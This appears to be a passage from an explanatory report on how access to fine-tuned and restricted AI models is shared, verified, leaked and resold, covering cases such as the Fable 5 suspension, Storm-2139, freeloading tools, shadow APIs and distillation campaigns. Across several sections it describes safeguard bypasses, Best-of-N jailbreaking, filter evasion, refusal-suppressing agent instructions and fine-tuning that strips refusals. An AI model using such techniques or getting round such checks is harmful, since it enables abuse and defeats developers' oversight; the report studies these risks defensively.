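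Microsoft allows one company to transfer a tuned model to another. An Azure tenant is normally a single company's directory of users and accounts. To deploy the firm's model in client A's tenant, someone needs an access token from each tenant and a contributor role for the Azure OpenAI resource in each, so neither company can make the transfer without the other's permission. The client can then run and pay for the model in its own account.

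The firm should also decide where the tuned model may be stored. Microsoft's Standard deployments keep data in the chosen region, while its cheaper Global Standard deployments may temporarily store the tuned weights elsewhere. A client that requires its data to stay in Europe might object, particularly if the model has memorised some of that data.

Copies make it harder to withdraw permission. AWS's *Update access to a shared model* says the owner can revoke a recipient's access by deleting the share, but the firm should check whether this also stops copies the recipient has already made. A Microsoft feature copies tuned models between regions and subscriptions within one tenant. The recipient can train the copy further, and the copy keeps working if the owner deletes the original. A firm that uses this feature has to record every copy, much as it would for a bearer credential.

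| Service | Who else can run the tuned model | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Other projects in the same organisation | An owner with an admin key grants access |
| Amazon Bedrock | Other accounts in the same AWS organisation | The recipient accepts and copies the model |
| Microsoft, deployment | Other subscriptions or tenants | The person deploying it has access to both sides |
| Microsoft, copying | Other subscriptions in the same tenant | The copy is independent of the original |

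In all four cases the model stays on the provider's servers. When customers tune a model from Microsoft's catalogue and run it through its serverless service, Microsoft promises them exclusive use of the tuned version but doesn't let them download it. The contractor at the isolated site therefore can't use any of these services.

With an open-weight model, the firm could take the result to that site. It could tune the model on its own machines or use a hosted service such as Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines. Tinker runs the training while the customer controls the data and the training method. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

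W′ = W + B·A

Here *W* is a table of weights in the original model, and *B* and *A* are much smaller tables that training fills in. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The addition is easy to share but useless without the original model. If the developer has published the original, anyone who receives the addition can run the tuned model, and only the licence limits what they do with it. If the original is closed, the developer could give away the addition and still control every use of the tuned model.

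### OpenAI's withdrawal of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI began offering self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026 the company announced that it would close the service in three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run one |
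| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" because newer models follow instructions better and prompting is now cheaper and faster. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize argued that a few companies were training models more than ever, while most had turned to improving the prompts, tools and tests around the models. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a task such as matching a house style, which the firm could probably do by putting a few sample reports in the prompt.

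The three dates affect only the right to start a job. Customers can keep running a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. A later version of the schedule lists 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

If the firm finished tuning GPT-4.1 on 5 January, it could use the result for only nine days. It also couldn't move to a newer base model within the same service, because OpenAI won't add models during the wind-down, according to Sawers. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a retired model by buying dedicated capacity, but they have to ask its sales team.

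OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster schedule. But it announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, three months ahead, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its schedule. A firm that depends on a tuned model should keep its training file and tests, because it may have to fine-tune and test another model at short notice.

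The same base model can stay available longer from another provider. Microsoft planned to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o's August 2024 release running until 31 March 2027, 11 weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date. It promised that customers who started fine-tuning that release with Microsoft by 31 March could continue training on it until at least the end of September 2026. Microsoft's deployment guide also covers tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In May, Sawers reported that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI platform, and that customers could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

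### What a fine-tuning cap can count

The budget rules described earlier can also apply to fine-tuning, with different units. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples. The number of steps is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

If the firm trains on its 500 reports for three epochs in batches of five, the job takes 300 steps. At 400 tokens a report, the model trains on 600,000 tokens.

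| Cap | What it limits | How a customer could still exceed the intended limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The size of the training file | Use very long examples or more epochs |
| Steps | The number of changes to the weights | Put more examples in each batch |
| Trained tokens | The amount of text, counting repeats | Choose a larger model |
| Jobs | The number of training runs | Make each run bigger |
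| Computation | The total work | Choose a smaller model and train it for longer |

A cap on the number of examples in each job is weak if customers can use one tuned model as the base for the next. With a limit of 100 examples per job, the firm could train on all 500 reports in five jobs. To prevent this, the provider has to add up the examples from every job that led to the final checkpoint. It should also count jobs across all of a customer's projects. Otherwise, eight contractors who are each allowed one job could run eight jobs in total.

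These caps help control costs and limit how many models a provider has to test. Staying within them is very weak evidence that the result is safe, because fifty well-chosen examples may change a model's behaviour more than 5,000 repetitive ones.

Computation is an even poorer guide. A common estimate for training a language model is

computation = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each weight and token. Producing an answer takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of training data, the estimate is

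6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Eight NVIDIA H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, could do that much arithmetic in under four hours. LoRA needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic, because it skips most of the work of adjusting the original weights.

A frontier training run might take 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and this fine-tune would use a little over a millionth of that. A chip licence or reporting rule that applies only to large training runs won't cover it. Lowering the limit to 10¹⁹ operations wouldn't help much. It would cover this job but not the firm's 600,000-token job on the same model, which needs only about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A job of that size that removed the model's refusals would also fall below the limit. A developer that wants to prevent harmful tuning has to control who can start jobs and test the resulting models.

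### The EU's one-third guideline

European law uses computation for a different purpose, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties of its own. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and have a copyright policy, among other things. Providers have further duties if their models pose systemic risk, meaning risks on a very large scale. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if it changes the original significantly. The guidelines suggest that using more than one third of the original's training computation for the modification indicates a significant change.

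If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The 100-million-token fine-tune used 4.2 × 10¹⁹, so the company would have to use about 240,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

The company may not know how much computation the original took, because developers often keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the amount, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Dividing each threshold by 6 × 70 billion gives the number of tokens needed to reach it:

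| Original model | Threshold | Tokens needed to tune a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have used 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | 24 trillion |
| Systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |
| Other general-purpose model, computation unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |

Even the lowest threshold is almost 800 times the size of the example, so the firm could tune a new model for every client with its 600,000 tokens and stay far below the threshold.

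A high threshold makes sense because treating every customer with a tuned model as a provider would create a lot of paperwork for changes as minor as a preferred report format. A modifier that crosses the threshold has provider duties only for the modification, so it doesn't have to document the whole original model.

But the threshold measures how much computation a modification uses, not how much it changes the model's behavior. A company could remove most of a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation and, under the threshold, not count as the provider of the modified model. The one-third figure is only an indication, so regulators could still argue that such a change was significant, but a company planning a small fine-tune would have little reason to expect them to.

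## Verifying who is using the model behind an intermediary

If the security firm builds a service that forwards client A's requests to its tuned model, every request reaches the developer under the firm's credential. The developer can confirm that the firm has permission, but not whether a request came from client A's head of security, a temporary worker or a stranger who guessed someone's password.

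For ordinary access, a developer may not need to know who is using its model through an intermediary, as long as the intermediary pays its bill. The user's identity matters when permission depends on a fact about them, such as whether they have passed vetting, or when someone the developer has banned could regain access through one of its customers. In June 2026 the US government made permission to use two Anthropic models depend on nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check.

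### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report.

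On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg account reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

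Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, it explained only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance". On 30 June, Anthropic explained that it had done so because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Ordinary account records couldn't have established users' nationalities. A network address can suggest where a request came from, but not that the engineer who sent it from Chicago is French. A company's payment details reveal even less about its staff.

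The order could also affect people who had never opened an Anthropic account. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export". For example, a company's Canadian contractor might use an internal code-review tool that sends her code to Fable 5 through the API. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use can count as a deemed export, whether the foreign user is an employee, a contractor or someone at an affiliate. An AI agent that forwards her code overnight raises the same problem. A tool that automatically adopts the newest model could have started calling Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone at the company choosing it.

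Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every connection that could call a controlled model, including through alternative model names, fallback settings and outside services. It then advises them to work out who can use each connection, disable or reroute it where necessary, and record when access stopped and which model replaced the controlled one. For a company with dozens of tools, this is far more work than checking a list of logins.

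Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order treated use of a model through an API as a controlled "release". In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had previously said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If remote use counts as an export, an operator that offers a controlled model inside its own product may need to know its users' nationalities too.

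On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. This was much easier to enforce, because a server can check whether a credential belongs to a listed organisation without knowing the user's nationality. But the quoted exemption does not mention contractors, so a listed firm would have needed advice before letting a Canadian contractor use the model. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

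The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds regained access soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's announced remedy was a new classifier rather than a nationality check. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government had first restricted who could use Fable 5, and it lifted that restriction after Anthropic limited what the model would do for all users. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 gave little protection against this technique.

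### What a developer can find out

A developer that does need to know about the people behind an operator has four main sources of evidence:

| Method | What it can prove | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks each user | Someone with a genuine ID and a matching face opened the account | The developer or its verification firm gets the ID |
| Operator vouches for its users | The operator claims to have checked them | The operator knows the names; the developer may get only labels |
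| User proves one attribute | A trusted issuer confirmed that fact about the holder of a key | The developer learns the attribute |
| Auditor inspects logs | What each account asked and what the model answered | The auditor may read prompts |

### Checking every user

Anthropic has begun checking identities for some uses of Claude. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure, which the verification firm Persona runs. A user presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

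These checks wouldn't necessarily have helped in June. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes that most US states don't record citizenship on driving licences, and that foreign nationals on visas can get them. A passport may not be enough either, because US export rules generally don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so a French citizen with a green card would have to show both documents. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the ID checks were unrelated to the two models, and the company had announced its work with Persona in April, two months before the order.

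Checking every user is particularly awkward behind an intermediary. If client A has 40 employees who use the firm's service, all 40 would have to prove their identity to a developer they have no contract with. The firm would also reveal its customers to the developer, which might sell a competing service.

Users also have reasons to object to identity checks. Botcrawl points out that some security workers may not want to attach a government ID to sensitive work, and that collecting these records creates a new target for thieves. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. The chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks.

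Anthropic's help page gives no figures for how often the verification process rejects genuine users. It lists blurry photos, expired documents and technical faults among the causes of failure. People who fail can try again. Even a small error rate could affect many people. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and wrongly rejecting 1% of 100 million users would shut out a million.

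### Relying on the operator

The firm has its contractors' contracts and has probably met them, so it can check who they are more easily than the developer can. It could then attach a signed statement to each request: "User 5 works for us, and we checked her passport on 3 May." The developer can verify the firm's signature but can't confirm that anyone looked at the passport.

The firm may also have a reason to be careless, because every extra user brings in money. The developer can counter this by requiring the firm to keep records as evidence and checking a random sample of them. Suppose the firm vouches for 200 users and has invented the records for 10 of them. An auditor who examines 20 records has about a 66% chance of finding at least one fake. Examining 50 raises the chance to about 95%. A small sample can therefore deter large-scale cheating, but it will probably miss a single false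 record, which could belong to the user the developer most wants to exclude.

The exemption of 26 June relied on operators in much the same way. The government approved organisations and left them to decide which people were their employees, so Anthropic did not receive the employees' names. Under the original order, a company would have needed to sort its staff by nationality, and many employees would probably not want their employer to keep a record of that.

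Vouching gets less reliable as the chain gets longer. Client A checks its staff and vouches for them to the firm, which vouches for client A to the developer. If client A stops checking, the firm can keep vouching for it without knowing that its assurances are no longer true.

Automated agents also make it less clear whom the operator should name as the user. A contractor might start an agent that reads a colleague's code, sends it to the model and posts the answer where a client can read it. Recording only the contractor would satisfy a rule about who may start a task, but an export rule might also require the names of the people who receive the answer.

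### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A user could instead carry a digital credential and reveal only the fact that the developer needs. In a common design, an issuer such as a government first lists facts about the person. For each fact it picks a random number, called a salt, and computes

hᵢ = Hash(saltᵢ, factᵢ)

The issuer then signs the list of hashes together with the person's public key. Suppose the facts are the contractor's name, her date of birth and "may use export-controlled software". She sends the developer the signed list, but reveals the text and the salt only for the last fact. The developer hashes those two together, finds the result in the list and verifies the issuer's signature. It can't work out her name or date of birth from their hashes because it doesn't have the salts. If the hashes were unsalted, the developer could find her date of birth by hashing all of the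 roughly 37,000 dates in the past century, which would take a computer a fraction of a second.

When the request passes through the firm's gateway, the contractor also has to sign a hash of her prompt together with a fresh number from the developer. Otherwise the gateway could attach her proof to a request from someone who doesn't qualify. She could still submit a friend's question herself, as she could with any other credential.

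If she uses the same signed list every time, the developer can recognise it and link her requests. To prevent this, the issuer could give her a batch of single-use credentials, or she could use a zero-knowledge proof, as in the anonymous payment schemes described earlier. But complete anonymity would prevent the developer from banning her for misuse. A compromise is to give her a different, fixed pseudonym with each developer. A developer could then block her pseudonym without learning her name, as long as the issuer doesn't let her get a second one with that developer.

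Someone also has to issue a credential that certifies the relevant fact. Governments record people's birth dates, but they don't usually certify that someone is a competent and trustworthy penetration tester. Anthropic's current checks wouldn't accept this kind of credential anyway, because the company requires a physical ID and refuses digital and mobile ones.

### Inspecting the logs afterwards

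Logs help when a user passes every identity check and then misuses the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but a stored log would show all the attempts together.

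Other patterns are less obvious. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could come from an honest security worker.

Intermediaries make such patterns harder to interpret. If the firm sends all eight contractors' requests under one label, eight legitimate jobs may look like one attack. Conversely, an attacker who uses accounts at several operators may go unnoticed because each account may look harmless. An auditor can therefore misread the logs unless the operator labels its users consistently.

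Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for its Covered Models, which include the Fable and Mythos models, and automated systems examine them. Staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each time a reviewer opens one. If an attacker spreads the work over several months, Anthropic may still delete the early requests before the later ones arrive, unless an early one is flagged.

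### When somebody else keeps the logs

A model's developer may not have access to usage logs when customers reach the model through a cloud platform. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June, Amazon Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. With earlier models, this data stayed inside AWS, which was one reason many companies chose Bedrock. A German user called the change a "deal breaker", and a customer with health records asked whether it would now need a separate legal agreement with Anthropic.

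AWS has since reversed the arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it now keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but it doesn't share them with Anthropic. Customers who chose the old data-sharing setting can leave it in place, but it no longer sends Anthropic anything. Google's cloud also keeps the retained data within its own systems.

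This protects customers' secrets from one more company, but it also splits the evidence of misuse between companies. An attacker could send part of a job through Bedrock, part through Google and the rest through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's classifiers still check every request as it arrives, but no one company can examine all the stored prompts together. To detect the pattern, the companies would have to exchange warnings about suspicious users, which is harder because the same person may use a different name with each company.

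With zero data retention, the developer may have no log to inspect. Anthropic normally rules it out for Covered Models, but its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible customers' internal business applications. The company plans to replace this exception with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Certain products built on Claude may also offer the exception to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Such an operator can pass on an exemption from retention along with access to the model, which leaves the developer with less information about the people who use the model through that operator.

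OpenAI has treated this loss of visibility as a reason to limit access. Botcrawl reported that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for security work, it warned that it might restrict access for customers with zero data retention and those using the model through other companies' platforms. Under Private Safety Processing, the newer system described earlier, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

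This works well when one contractor misuses the firm's account, because the firm can read the prompts and find out who sent them. If the firm itself is secretly selling access to strangers, the full alert goes to the people responsible. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the category and severity, but it would have to rely on the firm to explain who had been using it.

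## How delegated access leaks, and how it is resold

Strangers have repeatedly used AI models through somebody else's permission. In the best-documented cases, the credentials were genuine, but either the wrong people had them or they allowed more than the developer intended.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the restricted model for Project Glasswing's members, on 7 April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a few outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

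*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's login credentials.

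Anthropic has confirmed an investigation, but not that the access took place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes the company's 22 April statement that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment.

| | Anthropic's statements in April | Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A vendor's environment, according to the report under investigation | A contractor's access and a guessed address |
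| Extent | No evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems | The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models |
| Use | No details | Harmless tasks such as building simple websites |
| End of access | Not confirmed | The group still had access when Bloomberg published |

Jungco writes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. The investigation's findings don't seem to be public, so it is hard to say what Anthropic changed as a result.

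It is also unclear which check was missing. If the contractor's job didn't involve Mythos, the vendor's environment accepted the contractor's credential for a model the job didn't require. A credential limited to a list of permitted models would have blocked the group, however good its guess was. But if the contractor was supposed to test Mythos, that limit wouldn't have helped, because the contractor was lending friends a credential that properly included Mythos.

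The story came out because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, two weeks of use by strangers had not triggered an alert. Software that searches for cyberattacks might not have flagged a few people building websites.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. However, the leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so approving fewer companies might not have prevented it.

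### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using API keys stolen from its customers to produce illicit content with the Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold access at various prices; and users, who mostly wanted sexual images of celebrities. The providers ran servers that used stolen keys to pass users' requests to Microsoft. As with the security firm's gateway, the model's server received a valid key that didn't identify who had written the request.

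The permission here was a customer's right to send requests, which the customers had never meant to pass on. Nothing checked who was presenting the key. Microsoft also says the network got around the filters that should have blocked the images, so a stolen key alone didn't give users everything they wanted.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court in Virginia let it seize a website that the network relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the network began to blame one another. Some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, and one claimed that a single provider's service had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published that figure but did not endorse it.

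By February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of breaking laws on computer fraud, copyright protection and organised crime, and of producing thousands of harmful images. The complaint also shows how hard it is to pursue resellers abroad. To argue that the court had power over them, Microsoft had to rely partly on the fact that companies in Virginia manage the ".org" and ".net" web addresses they used.

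Three of the users Microsoft added to the case had apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so a filter for harmful images wouldn't have caught them. The affected customers might have caught them by checking their bills or setting a low spending alert.

### How many keys are exposed

Leaked keys are useful to thieves because the owners often don't cancel them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research by Meli and colleagues, who found large numbers of passwords and keys in public code on GitHub. Many still worked long after their owners had published them.

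AI agents can also leak keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of posts and comments by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for them. The scan found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents, and at least one had the format of an Anthropic key. These strings may not all be working keys. One agent accounted for 8,118 of the 25,376 possible security problems of all kinds, which suggests that a few careless or hostile operators can greatly inflate such totals.

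A key can also leak without any mistake by the customer. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored with its Spaces service. It advised the affected customers to replace them. A thief can target thousands of customers' keys at once by attacking a platform that stores them.

Some model servers accept requests without a key. Zenity Labs put decoy servers on the internet and watched three operators take them over between March and May 2026. Two connected them to automated penetration-testing software. The third used a coding agent with instructions designed to suppress its refusals. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they show that people looking for free access may want it for more than chat. If the security firm left its gateway open in this way, such an operator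 could use the firm's permission without stealing a key.

### Free accounts turned into a service

Resellers can also start with a provider's free accounts. Willison describes a trade, apparently mostly in China, in which sellers also send customers' questions through companies' unprotected support chatbots, or pay by card and then reverse the charge. Buyers want lower prices or access from countries the developer excludes, and some collect the answers to train their own models.

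*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied software that makes part of this possible, namely published projects that take free access meant for a website or app and offer it to other programs as an API. One project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a programming assistant. Chipotle had in effect given customers permission to ask for help with an order, but nothing checked that they used the chatbot for that.

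Two researchers independently classified 70 possible projects and agreed closely. The team then used features of the confirmed projects to search GitHub for more. It found 513 projects, which together used 64 AI services. Just over half of the projects used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

The team traced 1,588 separate routes from these projects to a model. On 304 of them, the software could choose among or rotate through several accounts. This exploits the weakness in per-account caps described earlier, because each account can stay below its own limit.

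Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026. This suggests rapid growth but may overstate it, because people delete old projects or abandon them when a website changes. Readers also can't tell from published code how many requests pass through it. Ten projects received 89% of the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A provider that could reliably detect these ten tools might therefore stop a large share of the traffic, at least until their developers changed them.

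Hou and colleagues reported their findings to the providers. Nearly all the services already banned at least one of the practices involved, so the providers mainly lacked a way to detect them.

### Shadow APIs

Buyers from unofficial resellers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. Shadow APIs sell access to well-known models in places where the developer doesn't, use the seller's own keys or credits, and don't disclose where the answers come from.

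Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind papers from two major AI conferences and found 92 projects that used a language model's API, including 21 that used a shadow API. They traced the addresses of those shadow APIs to other projects and found 17 services that appeared in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 have since closed.

The team then bought access from three popular sellers and tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 combinations. It used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. This method relies on natural differences between models, unlike the secret fingerprints described earlier, which a developer adds to each copy.

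In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the answers most closely matched a different model:

| Model sold | Model the answers resembled | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
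| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length first | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek model | 1 |

In three more cases the closest match was the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

Some of the 11 mismatches behind the 45.83% figure may not be cheating. In four of them, the answers resembled a larger or newer model from the same company, which a seller would have little reason to substitute secretly. The tool may have confused two related models, or the seller may have sent requests for an old model to its successor. The cases in which answers sold as GPT-5 resembled a small free model look much more like cheating.

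Random error is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three not. It wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest combinations on average. But the test included only three honest models, so the error rate for the other models could be higher.

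Customers may struggle to notice when one model is substituted for another. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% and GPT-4o mini scored 44.61%, so a customer who tried those questions would probably suspect nothing. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three sellers, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why.

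The sellers' versions also changed the results of safety tests. On one kind of attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmful answers through the official API and about 0.67 through the sellers. A safety researcher testing through a shadow API would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the 14 services they didn't test, and they don't claim to know what any seller intended. Still, the audit shows that unofficial delegation carries a risk for the buyer. Unlike an approved customer, who can ask the developer which model answered a request, someone who bought access from a stranger has to take the seller's word for it and trust the seller with every prompt.

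### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some buyers want the model's answers as training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the companies reached it through commercial resellers.

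| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. DeepSeek's share could still matter because some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is especially useful for training.

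Each account averaged about 670 exchanges. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days that would be about 22 a day, which is less than a busy programmer might send. A cap on each account would have to be very low to stop such campaigns.

The access controls lacked a check that could recognise many accounts as a single customer. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, spread them across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. It replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

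Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing and thousands of variations on one narrow prompt. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

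Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions and that technical data linked some accounts to particular staff. Its report doesn't include that data, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it has long supported. These are reasons to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the accusation false.

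Lichtenberg (2026) treats the accusation as part of a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is normal industry practice. Distillation is common, and Anthropic accepts it as a legitimate method but objects to who did it in this case and how they got access. The fake accounts make its complaint stronger than it would be against a paying customer that openly saved the answers it received and trained on them.

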